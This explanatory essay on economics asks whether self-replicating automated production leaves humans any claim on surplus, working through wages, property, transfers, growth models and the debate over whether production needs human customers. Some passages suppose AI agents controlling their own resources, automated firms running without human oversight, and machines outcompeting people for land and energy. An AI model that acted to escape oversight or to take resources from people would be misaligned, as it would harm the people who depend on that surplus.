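# Self-replicating production and human claims on economic surplus

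## What is economic surplus, and through what channels do people claim it?

Economic surplus is the part of an economy's output that remains after replacing everything used up in making it, including seed, fuel, worn machines, and the workers' food and shelter. People receive a share of output through wages, income from things they own, or transfers such as pensions and benefits. Each of these is a claim on value, meaning a recognised title to part of what the economy produces. In rich countries, wages are the largest of these claims, and they depend on someone needing the work.

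That need might shrink if production becomes self-replicating, meaning that machines make all the inputs for more machines, directly or through a supply chain. Whoever controls such production could put the surplus into more machines year after year and hire fewer people each time. What would then happen to people's claims on the surplus?

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy with "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that perform tasks as workers do but that a firm can own, copy and accumulate like capital. Workers' savings at first fund part of the investment in automation, so displacing workers too fast can leave too little money for automation. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which saving from the income earned by machines and software pays for all investment. After breakaway, automation no longer depends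 on workers' savings, but some people may still hold jobs, and the pay in those jobs may even rise.

### Surplus in the classical sense

The concept of economic surplus comes from the classical economists, who wrote between the late seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries. According to *The agents of production are the commodities themselves* (Kurz, 2006), they defined it as what remained of a year's gross output after subtracting the means of production used up and the workers' subsistence. They treated necessary wages as an input like any other. In 1821, for example, James Mill listed the labourer's food alongside his tools and raw materials.

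Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain. It keeps 20 for seed and its farm workers eat 50, so the surplus is 30. That 30 can go to a landlord to consume, feed additional workers who clear new land, or go to the farm workers as pay above subsistence. Kurz notes that the classical writers mostly assumed the propertied classes got all of the surplus as rent and profit, and that only some of these writers went on to discuss a share for workers.

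The classical surplus is a quantity of goods that somebody can eat, invest or tax. In modern textbooks, surplus measures how much a buyer and a seller gain from a trade, by their own valuations. If a buyer would pay 10 for a ticket and pays 6, she has a consumer surplus of 4. If the seller would have accepted 5, he has a producer surplus of 1. Alfred Marshall did much to change the meaning at the end of the nineteenth century. *Social surplus approach* describes his version as resting on subjective concepts, and Kurz shows the same shift in Marshall's idea of cost, which became the exertion of workers and the waiting of savers. "Surplus" has the classical sense from here on.

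Under the classical definition, automation turns the workers' food from a cost of production into part of the surplus. Suppose machines take over the village's fields, and their fuel and repairs cost the equivalent of 10 tonnes. The surplus is now 70 tonnes, because the workers' 50 tonnes no longer count as a cost. The village still has the same number of people to feed, but they now need some other claim to that food.

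National accounts subtract the wear on equipment and buildings from output but, unlike the classical definition of surplus, do not subtract workers' subsistence. In the third quarter of 2025, US gross domestic product ran at an annual rate of $31.1 trillion, and the wear on fixed capital was $5.1 trillion, about a sixth of that (Federal Reserve, 2026). National income, at $25.6 trillion, is roughly the rest and includes both workers' subsistence and the surplus.

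### Factor shares and what moves them

The labour share is the fraction of income paid for human work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. Both depend on which measure of income is the denominator. Employee pay was 61.5% of US national income in the Federal Reserve's figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, but it covers only nonfarm business and divides by output before subtracting depreciation.

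Capital accumulates when firms build more of it than wears out. A firm with 100 machines that scraps 10 a year and builds 10 still has 100 at the end of the year. If it builds 15, it has 105, and the extra five came out of surplus.

In the standard account, wages depend on marginal product, which is the output added by one more unit of an input. If ten bakers make 100 loaves a day and an eleventh raises the total to 106, the marginal product of a baker is six loaves, although the average is above nine. A competitive employer will pay no baker more than six loaves' worth. At that rate, eleven bakers receive 66 of the 106 loaves, a labour share of 62% (ignoring the cost of flour), and the owner of the ovens gets the rest. The calculation does not include what a baker needs to live on. If a robot can replace any baker for two loaves a day, competition pushes the wage towards two loaves.

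How the shares move as capital grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital replaces labour:

σ = (% change in capital per worker) ÷ (% change in the wage relative to the cost of capital)

When σ is above one, economists call capital and labour gross substitutes. Below one they are gross complements. Take an economy with an output of 100, of which 60 is wages, and double its capital while the number of workers stays the same. Under the usual constant-elasticity formula, Y = 100 × (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ) with ρ = 1 − 1/σ and with K and L both starting at 1, the results are these (for σ = 1 the formula has a limiting form):

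| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 94 | 75% |
| 1 | 132 | 79 | 60% |
| 2 | 136 | 70 | 51% |

In the bottom row, labour's share falls from 60% to 51% while total wages rise from 60 to 70. This result applies to ordinary capital, which in this formula always makes workers more productive. Machines that do the workers' own tasks can have a different effect. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding artificial labour raises total labour income if it is a weak enough substitute for human labour, and lowers it if it is a strong one.

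### The income identity

All the ways in which people receive income fit into one line:

**human income = wages + return on human-owned capital and land + transfers**

It is true by definition, but it requires a decision about how to treat profits that firms keep. Here, retained profits count as human income only once a firm pays them out. A shareholder may own retained profit on paper, and her shares may rise in value because of it, but selling the shares only moves cash to her from another person.

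In a simple example with no government yet, an economy produces 100 after replacing worn-out machines. It pays people 60 in wages and 35 in property income, and firms retain 5, so human income is 95. The wage and retained shares are not far from those in the US, where undistributed profits were 5.2% of national income in the third quarter of 2025. The property share is too high, since dividends, rent and interest made up about 14% of US national income, and the earnings of the self-employed, which mix work with ownership, another 8%. Apart from wages and undistributed profits, nearly all the rest was taxes on production and on company profits.

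If wages fall to 5 while output stays at 100, property income and transfers together must rise from 35 to 90 to keep human income at 95. The table shows two ways this can happen, one case in which human income falls short, and one in which output also grows.

| Case | Output | Wages | Property income paid to people | Transfers | Human income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 35 | 0 | 95 | 95% |
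| Firms pay out the 55 saved on wages | 100 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 95 | 95% |
| Firms retain the 55 | 100 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Firms retain it and the state taxes it away for benefits | 100 | 5 | 35 | 55 | 95 | 95% |
| Output grows tenfold, human income does not | 1,000 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 95 | 9.5% |

When firms pay out the 55, total human income stays the same but its distribution changes. A household that lived on wages and owned nothing gets none of the 90. A tax on dividends could fund benefits for that household, but human income would remain at 95 because the tax only moves money from some people to others. Transfers raise the total only when they draw on income that was not already reaching people, which in the table is the retained profit that firms would otherwise spend on machines.

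Actual retained profits are volatile. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net private saving* (2026) shows undistributed US profits falling from an annual rate of $1,466 billion at the end of 2024 to $1,080 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then rising to $1,618 billion by the first quarter of 2026. I would not read a trend into these figures.

A country's income can also flow abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the competitive return on robots from the rent that foreign owners of AI intellectual property collect as licence fees. In its simulations, corporate, robot and compute taxes largely fail to capture that rent, and only a levy in the country where the income arises does. Even if the world's automation is human-owned, people in a country that imports it may therefore benefit little.

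### Amounts and fractions

A person's absolute claim is how much they can buy, and their relative claim is the fraction of all output they command. The last row of the table shows that the relative claim can fall even when the absolute claim does not. With output at 1,000 and human income still at 95, people can buy as much as before if prices have not changed, but their relative claim has fallen by nine-tenths.

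*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy of this type. Humans and a transformative AI both accumulate physical capital, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero even though the AI respects human property. The paper concludes that humans will no longer benefit from growth. That is a serious relative loss, but the human economy is only "relatively stagnant", which could be true without anyone becoming poorer.

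Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, warn that without redistribution, technology that replaces workers may shrink their share of national income and may also make them worse off in absolute terms. A smaller share can lead to an absolute loss through prices. If other buyers grow rich enough to bid up housing land, an unchanged income of 95 buys less housing.

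### Three senses of human standing

Human standing means people's position as claimants, and it can rest on quite different supports.

One way people claim economic surplus is by being needed in production. Horses had no other claim to their hay. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, describes how they lived in symbiosis with people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms.

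People can also claim surplus without working, because the law recognises them as owners. A landlord whose work nobody wants still collects rent. But the law could come to recognise other owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity, the "A-corp", through which AI agents would control their own resources. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers automated businesses that could run indefinitely without human oversight, including some whose owner nobody can trace.

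Last, people may be morally or politically entitled to a share whether or not they work or own anything. Most people believe this about newborn children. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends the idea to displaced workers, arguing that it is a category error to treat lost wages as evidence of lost human worth, and that claims on output therefore should not depend wholly on employment.

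People earn wages mostly because their work is needed, receive property income because they legally own assets, and receive transfers because they are entitled to them. These bases overlap, since property also depends on political will when a legislature can vote for a wealth tax as well as a pension.

### People and machines as users of output

So far machines have appeared only as things that people own. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes the economy without that assumption. In conventional economics, Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out, people are agents who consume and supply labour, while machines are objects that absorb investment and supply capital services. The two descriptions match line by line. Both people and machines absorb output, which maintains, improves or multiplies them, and both supply services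 in return. With h for humans and m for machines, his accounting is:

X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

In this model, the output that all groups of people and machines absorb adds up to total output Y. Y depends on the services L that each group supplies, the productivity A of those services, and a fixed factor T, such as land, that nobody can reproduce. The future number of people or machines depends on how much each group absorbs now. The model therefore treats consumption as the upkeep of people and investment as the upkeep of machines. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

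Machine absorption, in his sense, is output spent on maintaining, improving or multiplying machines, and the machines need not be conscious. It may also have no natural limit. *How to Count AIs* observes that an AI agent given more compute can perform more operations, whereas a person can eat only so much food.

Human absorption is people's income minus what they save. If people receive 95 and put 20 of it into new machines, they absorb 75. Absorption also doesn't determine who owns what. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, considers an economy in which machines absorb only their bare upkeep and people get everything else, including all the rent on land. The flows of goods are the same whether we describe the machines as owned by humans or as "emancipated but broke".

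Ordinary models treat machines only as objects, so investment matters only because it leads to later human consumption. Korinek's approach lets machine upkeep count as a final use of output. This makes it possible to study how output is divided between people and machines, and under what conditions machines could outcompete people for land and energy.

Korinek applies this division to US GDP for the second quarter of 2018, counting 68% as human absorption (consumption), 18% as machine absorption (investment) and 17% as shared (government). The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported. These figures are rough. Investment includes new houses, which people live in, and Korinek thinks the machine figure is far too low because firms record most spending on the upkeep of their AI systems as running costs rather than investment.

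## Can production reproduce itself without human workers?

Korinek's accounting, in which people and machines both absorb output, has a forerunner from the 1930s. The mathematician John von Neumann presented a model of a growing economy at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). In the model, goods are made mostly from other goods. For example, steel is used to build machines, which are used to make more steel. Workers enter the model only through the "necessities of life" they consume. Von Neumann counts these among the inputs, as the classical economists did, and assumes that all output beyond them goes back into production. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers.

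Von Neumann also assumed that producers could have as much labour as they wanted. This is unrealistic for human workers, who take about two decades to raise and whose numbers do not grow just because factories need more of them, but it would be fairly accurate for robots built by other robots.

### Goods that make goods

Take an economy with two goods, machines and power. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.5 units of machines and 0.2 of power. Making one unit of power uses up 0.2 units of machines and 0.5 of power. As a matrix, the inputs are:

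M = [ 0.5  0.2 ; 0.2  0.5 ]

With 70 units of each good, this economy can make 100 of each, since the two processes together need 50 + 20 units of both. In the next period the 100 become 143. The economy grows by 43% a period, and it can keep doing so for as long as it reinvests everything. In general, the growth factor is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of M, which here is 0.7. (The eigenvalue is the amount of each good that goes in per unit that comes out, when the economy makes the goods in the proportions that suit steady growth.)

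If the largest eigenvalue were above one, each round of production would use up more than it made and the economy would shrink. Von Neumann allowed for this case, in which the known processes are unproductive. In his terms, production is self-replicating when the largest eigenvalue is below one and the inputs include no human work.

He also proved that in equilibrium the interest factor equals the growth factor. In the example both goods have the same price, so inputs worth 70 turn into output worth 100, and competition among producers pushes the interest rate to 43%. The equality holds because nobody in the model spends property income on themselves.

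Now suppose that for every unit of each good that the next period will produce, people take 0.1 units of that good from the current stock. This adds 0.1 to each number on the diagonal of M, which raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.8 and lowers growth to 25% per period. People are then taking one-eighth of each period's output. After ten periods the economy is about 9 times its original size, compared with 35 times if people take nothing.

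The amount people receive has also grown ninefold, and their share has stayed at one-eighth. If they instead took a fixed quantity every period, growth would rise back towards 43% and their share would fall towards zero, although nobody would consume less than before.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the people work. But if production does not need them, the economy could physically run, and grow faster, without paying them the 0.1.

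### Growth with one good

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a version with a single good, in which machines make machines:

growth rate of the machine stock = sA − d

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the fraction of output that owners reinvest, and d is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. This growth rate is the replication rate for a given s.

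Suppose A is 0.4 and d is 0.1. A hundred machines then build 40 a year, and 10 wear out. If people consume half the output and owners reinvest the other 20 machines' worth, the stock grows by 10% a year and doubles in about 7 years. If owners reinvest everything, it grows by 30% a year and doubles in 2.3 years. If they reinvest less than a quarter, the stock shrinks.

Growth of this kind can continue without any new technology because output rises in exact proportion to the number of machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that if doubling the machines raises output by even slightly less than double, diminishing returns eventually end the explosive growth.

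The objection is correct about the long run, but the long run may be very far away. Suppose machines have an exponent of 0.95 in the production formula, just below the 1 that would let growth continue indefinitely, and a fixed factor such as land accounts for the rest. (Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5%.) With the numbers above and half of output reinvested, the machine stock stops growing only when it reaches about a million times its initial size. This assumes machines can partly substitute for scarce land. If they cannot, growth stops much sooner.

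### When robots can make robots

The one-good formula leaves out inputs that a robot factory may need, such as steel, software, lathes, and people to do the jobs that robots cannot. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) worked out the conditions a robot factory must meet for the whole economy to end up automated.

The model economy has many industries. Each combines equipment, such as ovens and lathes, with tasks that either people or robots can do. In principle, robots could do every task alone, although at first that may cost too much. There is no technical progress.

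The key condition is Ray and Mookherjee's self-replication condition, which concerns only the industry that makes robots. It holds if one robot's work, with unlimited equipment, would yield more than one robot. In their worked example, a unit of human work with unlimited equipment yields at most two units of robot services. A robot does ν times the work of a person, so one robot yields at most 2ν robots, and the condition holds if ν is above one-half. The condition always holds where equipment can easily replace work in robot making (an elasticity of substitution of one or more).

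If it holds, there is a limit on the price of robots. Let p be the price of robot services, measured against the rent on a unit of equipment. When robots make robots, p has to cover the equipment and the robots that the factory uses, which in the example gives:

p = ½ × (1 + √(p/ν))²

For robots as good as people (ν = 1), the equation's solution is 5.8, so robot services never cost more than 5.8 times the rent on equipment. At ν = 0.6, the limit is 66 times the rent. When ν is 0.5 or less, the equation has no solution and the price has no upper limit.

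A limit in robot making affects every other industry, because they all buy robots from it. A bakery or a hospital will not keep paying a wage far above what a robot would cost for the same work. But if robot makers need human workers, rising wages also raise the cost of robots, so robots never become decisively cheaper than workers.

Cheap robots also hold down the cost of building equipment, which keeps the return on capital from falling too low. If some households are patient enough to go on saving at that return, capital grows without limit while the number of people does not. Every industry that keeps growing must therefore get nearly all of its additional work from robots, and labour's share of national income tends to zero. In an earlier draft, Ray and Mookherjee (2020) describe this economy as behaving "as if" it had the simple one-good form, though no single industry in it does.

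The theorem describes a long-run limit and gives no dates. In the worked example, labour's share of national income stays at half for ever if ν is 0.50, but eventually falls to zero if ν is 0.51. At 0.51, however, the price limit is above 5,000, so wages could rise thousands of times over relative to the rent on equipment before any firm bought a robot. A robot that barely replicates would therefore make little difference on any timescale people plan for.

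Pay can also rise while workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Ray and Mookherjee show that all wages can grow without limit if there are always some jobs in which robots are very poor replacements for the last few people, and if the cost of retraining for those jobs is bounded. Where robots replace people at a fixed ratio, as in the worked example, wages stop rising.

### Ways for labour to keep its share

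Ray and Mookherjee then drop their assumptions one at a time. If robot factories cannot operate without people, labour keeps a positive share of income permanently, provided that equipment does not substitute too easily for work.

Some goods, such as live music or handmade pottery, may also need a person by their nature. Labour's long-run share of income then cannot exceed the share of spending that goes to these goods. They become steadily more expensive relative to everything robots make, so if buyers respond strongly to price, labour's share still falls to zero.

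People could also keep getting more skilled in their own occupations, so that skill accumulates as fast as equipment. This fails if each gain in skill costs more to acquire than the last, without limit. A surgeon has only one lifetime in which to train, while a firm can buy a second lathe for the price of the first.

The remaining possibility is that people's tastes keep shifting away from whatever machines can make unaided. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over more goods as they get richer, and that when they buy n goods, machines make √n of them unaided. Machines then make 10 goods when people buy 100, and 100 when people buy 10,000. Automation never stops, yet by that point 99% of spending goes to goods that people still help to make. Ray and Mookherjee think this is a demanding assumption about consumers' tastes. Tastes that are neutral between the two kinds of goods are not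 enough to preserve labour's share.

Technical progress could help workers if it favoured them, for instance by continually creating new tasks that only people can do at first. Ray and Mookherjee extend their model to let inventors choose whether to improve people, robots or equipment, with equal prospects in each. Labour's share still goes to zero, because an inventor's fees depend on how much firms spend on the input she improves, and firms spend relatively more on equipment and robots as capital accumulates.

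The need for people to make robots seems the least durable of these protections, because firms would have a large incentive to remove it and would only have to do so once. Buyers' preference for human work can protect workers regardless of what machines can do, but only as long as buyers have money and want human work enough to keep paying more for it.

### Fast-growing machines and a constant labour share

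Trammell and Korinek describe an edge case in which machines replicate without any human help and labour's share nevertheless stays constant. Machines alone make machines, so their stock grows at the rate sA − d. Consumption goods, however, need both machines and people:

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α)

The elasticity of substitution between machines and people in this formula is one, so people receive the fraction 1 − α of the value of consumption goods, however many machines there are.

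If half of the machines make more machines and α is 0.4, as in the earlier example, the machine stock grows by 10% a year, while consumption and total wages each grow by 4%. Labour receives 60% of the value of consumption goods, or 43% of total output if newly built machines are included at market prices. Both shares are constant. Because the price of machines keeps falling, their share of national income does not rise, even though the machine stock grows much faster than consumption.

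Ray and Mookherjee's result does not apply here because people are indispensable in making consumption goods. But the outcome is sensitive to how well machines can substitute for people in that sector. If machines are even slightly better substitutes (an elasticity above one), labour's share falls towards zero. If they are slightly worse, people become a bottleneck, and consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside for this reason and concentrate on machines that can replace people generally. The case still shows that what workers get depends on whether the goods people buy need human work, as well as on whether production can replicate itself.

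### Paying for more machines

An economy may be able to build more machines without having the savings to pay for them. Edhan and Hellman's "automation breakaway", the point at which saving from machine income alone pays for all investment, concerns this second requirement. Edhan and Hellman calculate a surplus:

breakaway surplus = saving from the income of capital and artificial labour − investment needed to continue automation

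Continued automation requires investment to replace what wears out and to automate some additional tasks. Suppose this investment costs 24, and the owners of capital and artificial labour earn 50 from them and save 40% of it. They save 20, so workers' savings must supply the other 4. If automation then moves 10 of income from wages to machines, the owners earn 60 and save 24, which covers the full cost.

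This could happen even if total output fell. If output dropped from 100 to 97 while machine income rose from 50 to 60, wages would fall from 50 to 37 and automation would still pay for itself. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, automating another task lowers output whenever artificial labour is too scarce or too unproductive to match the people it replaces. But they treat the minimum pace of automation as given, so they do not explain why firms would want to automate when doing so lowers output.

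Breakaway can also be temporary. It lasts only if each advance in automation raises machine owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the cost of automating further. In the simplest version of the model, automating an additional 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of tasks as when they do half. Machine owners could therefore fund automation on their own for a time and then need workers' savings again, although Edhan and Hellman note that the required pace might slow as fewer tasks remain.

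Edhan and Hellman find that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having, because they expect labour income to shrink. This can happen when outside finance carries extra costs and is expensive to give up all at once.

In the example, the owners of the machines receive the income of 60 and decide to save 40% of it. If these owners are people, breakaway ends the economy's dependence on workers' savings but leaves human property claims in place. Edhan and Hellman fix the saving rates in advance, so their model cannot show what would happen if owners chose to consume more.

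In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models an economy in which capitalists own all the assets and save more readily as they get richer, while workers spend their whole wage. AI capital does workers' tasks, which moves income towards the capitalists. Their saving lowers the long-run interest rate, which makes a larger capital stock worth holding. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states, with little capital or with a lot.

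Workers earn higher wages in the high-capital state because each works with more conventional capital, but their share of income is lower. If effective labour receives 60% of output and AI adds half as much labour as people supply, workers get 40% of output.

This result depends on Caballero's assumption that shortages of data, power or organisational capacity limit how much AI capital the economy can use. Below the limit, investors add AI labour and conventional capital in fixed proportion, and the wage stays flat. Once the economy reaches the limit, further investment goes into conventional capital alone, and wages rise. Without the limit, wages would not rise above that flat level.

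Caballero's economy also does not reach the high-capital state by itself, so self-financing growth may be possible and still not happen. If investors value capital correctly from the start, the economy stays where it is. To move it, they have to overvalue AI for a while and build a great deal of it. The capital remains and sustains itself if they have installed enough by the time they discover their mistake. Otherwise, the economy slides back.

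### How fast could a machine economy double?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He replaced the two goods above with 398 industries, using official figures on what each buys from the others, how much equipment and building stock it needs, and how quickly these wear out. The table shows the doubling time in years as he adds costs one at a time.

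| Included in the calculation | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| + robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| + delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| + people consume part of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder says the result is consistent with earlier estimates that also assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025). He measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change enormously in such an economy.

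Binder's most important assumption by far is that robots and AI can do every job. Their price matters less. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, output doubles in 2.1 years with plants running as they do now. He assumes no new technology apart from automation.

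The estimates also describe an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Construction would make up about 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%. This reorganisation would take time. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Consumption slows this growth without stopping it. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half of its output and gave people the other half would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people. He expects the actual reinvestment rate to be higher, because countries and companies would fear falling behind their competitors.

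One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, since chip making is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to hold back an economy designed for growth, but he conceded that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Industry averages also cannot show whether some small step in the supply chain still needs a person, and such a step would make Ray and Mookherjee's self-replication condition fail.

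Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That seems right as a rough limit, if the freed workers can learn the remaining task. They would also have strong bargaining power as production neared that limit.

Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth because they account for such "weak links." In their preliminary results, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, relative to a path without any acceleration, because the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. Most of the disagreement is about when automation will come. Binder starts from an economy where machines can already do everything, while Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation. They used ChatGPT to make that estimate, which they call the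 weakest part of their results so far.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses past surges in demand to estimate growth in the early stage, when people would still run the factories. During the Second World War, for example, US tank production rose more than fourfold a year. Applying the typical acceleration from such cases to established types of robot gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. This is close to Binder's range but easier to achieve, because a single product can expand quickly by drawing steel, power and workers from the rest of the economy, whereas a whole economy has to make all of its own inputs. The estimate mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to speed up production only after the first few waves.

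## Does production need human customers?

Many people believe that automation must eventually stop because machines do not buy goods. A firm that replaces its workers saves their wages, but those workers were also customers. If every firm does the same, too few people will be able to buy what the machines make. On this view, people would keep a claim on the surplus because producers need their money.

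The belief that production needs human customers combines two claims. The first is a prediction that mass layoffs would cause a recession. The second, which is much stronger, is that an economy cannot run at all unless people buy what it makes. Marxist economists debated the second claim more than a century ago.

### Machines made to make machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, a Ukrainian economist, argued from the 1890s that production creates its own market. He started from Marx's reproduction schemes, which divide an economy into industries making means of production and industries making consumer goods, and track what each buys from the other. Luxemburg (1913) quotes his argument at length in *The Accumulation of Capital* to attack it. He reasoned that every new product gives its seller the power to buy some other product, so everything sells as long as firms make goods in the right proportions,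 with enough steel for the machine builders and enough machines for the steelworks. He blamed crises on wrong proportions and thought total demand could grow even while people consumed less.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and people's consumption falls from 10 to 5:

| Use of output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing what production used up | 60 | 60 |
| Expanding production | 30 | 35 |
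| Human consumption | 10 | 5 |
| Total sold | 100 | 100 |

Firms sell everything in both columns. Bakers sell 5 less and machine builders sell 5 more.

The economy also grows faster after the change. If inputs of 60 yield 100, putting 95 back into production instead of 90 yields 158 in the next period instead of 150. Total demand therefore rises by 58%, from 100 to 158, just after human consumption has halved, as Tugan-Baranovsky said it could.

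The Marxist theorist Karl Kautsky objected that Tugan-Baranovsky got this result only by looking at the moment when a static economy starts to grow. The example partly supports him. If people keep receiving 5% of output, their consumption falls once, to 5, and then rises to 7.9 and 12.5 over the next two periods. They soon buy more than they did at the start, even though their share has halved. Their consumption keeps falling only if their share shrinks faster than output grows, which the scheme allows.

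Luxemburg thought the schemes proved nothing about real economies. Accumulation of this kind could continue for ever, she wrote, as long as "ink and paper do not run out". She also questioned its purpose, complaining that if coal, iron and machines exist to produce more coal, iron and machines, "we are running in circles". In her own theory, capitalism needed buyers in societies that were not yet capitalist.

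Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of evidence was that machine-making industries were growing faster than consumer industries. Luxemburg accepted this fact but rejected his interpretation, arguing that rising productivity has this effect in any economy and that a socialist economy serving only human needs would shift towards machinery even faster. Kautsky pointed out that hundreds of firms may contribute to a single shirt, including makers of rails and steam engines who never sell anything to consumers. For the same reason, heavy spending on data centres is not evidence that an economy has stopped serving people.

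In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) answered Luxemburg that production itself widens the limits of consumption, because it raises capitalists' income, employs additional workers and adds to the stock of means of production. If production needs no workers, only the capitalists' income and the added means of production remain. The table still balances, but it no longer includes people who own nothing.

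Korinek, whose accounting treats people and machines alike, calls it a fallacy that humans are necessary to provide demand. He describes a limiting case in which machines take over the economy's resources as a "well-functioning economy where machines produce solely for machines". His model can also be used to answer Luxemburg's question about purpose, because the economics is the same whether one describes a machine as pursuing a goal or as following a rule that turns the resources it absorbs into more machines.

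### When investors do not want to expand

Luxemburg was right that a balanced table does not make anyone invest. In the second column, somebody has to want 35 units of new machines. Tugan-Baranovsky's boldest claim was that supply would not exceed demand however little people consumed, but he was describing a planned economy whose leaders knew all demand and could move labour and capital freely.

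Suppose instead that people consume 5 and owners want to spend only 20 on new machines for expansion. With 60 spent on replacement, total spending is 85, so 15 of the 100 produced goes unsold. Firms cut production, so they need fewer replacements, and sales fall again. If replacement always takes 60% of output, the decline ends at an output of 62.5, of which 37.5 is replacement, 20 is expansion and 5 is consumption. The economy could still produce 100, but firms make only 62.5 because that is all they can sell.

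Either more consumption or more investment would end this slump. Another 15 of orders would bring output back to 100, whether the orders were for bread or for machines. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, reads Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption. On that reading, she and Tugan-Baranovsky disagreed about whether firms would keep investing, a question the schemes cannot settle.

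Many models of automation cannot settle the question either. Wossnig assumes that output is always at its potential and that investment fills whatever gap consumption leaves, so his simulated economy can never have a slump of this kind. *The principle of effective demand* (Hein 2015) describes an opposing tradition, heterodox macroeconomics, which holds that demand limits output in the long run as well as the short run. If that is correct, an automated economy could run below its capacity for decades. But the shortage would be of spending in general, which machines could supply as well as people could.

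### The layoff trap

The recession argument gained force in February 2026, when the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) observe in *The AI Layoff Trap* that public discussion increasingly treats the spiral of layoffs and lost spending as inevitable, and they ask why firms that could see it coming would not limit their layoffs.

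They answer that each firm keeps all of its savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales. In their example, workers spend half of their income on the goods of the sector they work in, and a worker who loses a job recovers 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits. Laying off someone who earned 100 therefore costs the sector 35 in sales. Suppose AI does the job for 80, a saving of 20, and costs nothing to install. A monopolist would keep the worker, since it would lose 35 to save 20. If two equal firms share the market, each bears only 17.5 of the lost sales, so each gains 2.5 by laying off a worker, whatever its rival does. If both firms lay off a worker, each ends up 15 worse off.

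In a version of their model that includes the cost of fitting AI into each job, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that when AI costs 30% of the wage and there are very many firms, firms automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits. They report that some excess automation remains even when owners spend part of their profits in the sector.

The mechanism is plausible, but it implies that competing firms automate too much, not that automation must stop for lack of customers. The basic model also has no recession in the usual sense, because firms keep making the same quantity and lose profit as the price falls until buyers take all of it. The model covers a single sector and does not track money that leaves it. If owners spend their savings on machines, machine builders gain the sales that other firms lose.

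In practice, the new orders might arrive long after the layoffs, and the economy could have a severe recession in between. Workers without savings would suffer most. But if investment in machines then ended the recession, output and profits could recover without anyone getting their wages back.

### The ascended economy

An economy without human customers would have to develop from one in which nearly every firm ultimately serves people. In *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagines how this could happen. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

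The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each step is profitable. Next, Alexander imagines that an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and that the batteries go into trucks carrying raw materials to other companies. Once this has happened everywhere, automated banks lend to automated firms that sell to one another, and the economy keeps growing.

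He reduces the idea to two firms, one that makes mining robots from steel and one that uses those robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

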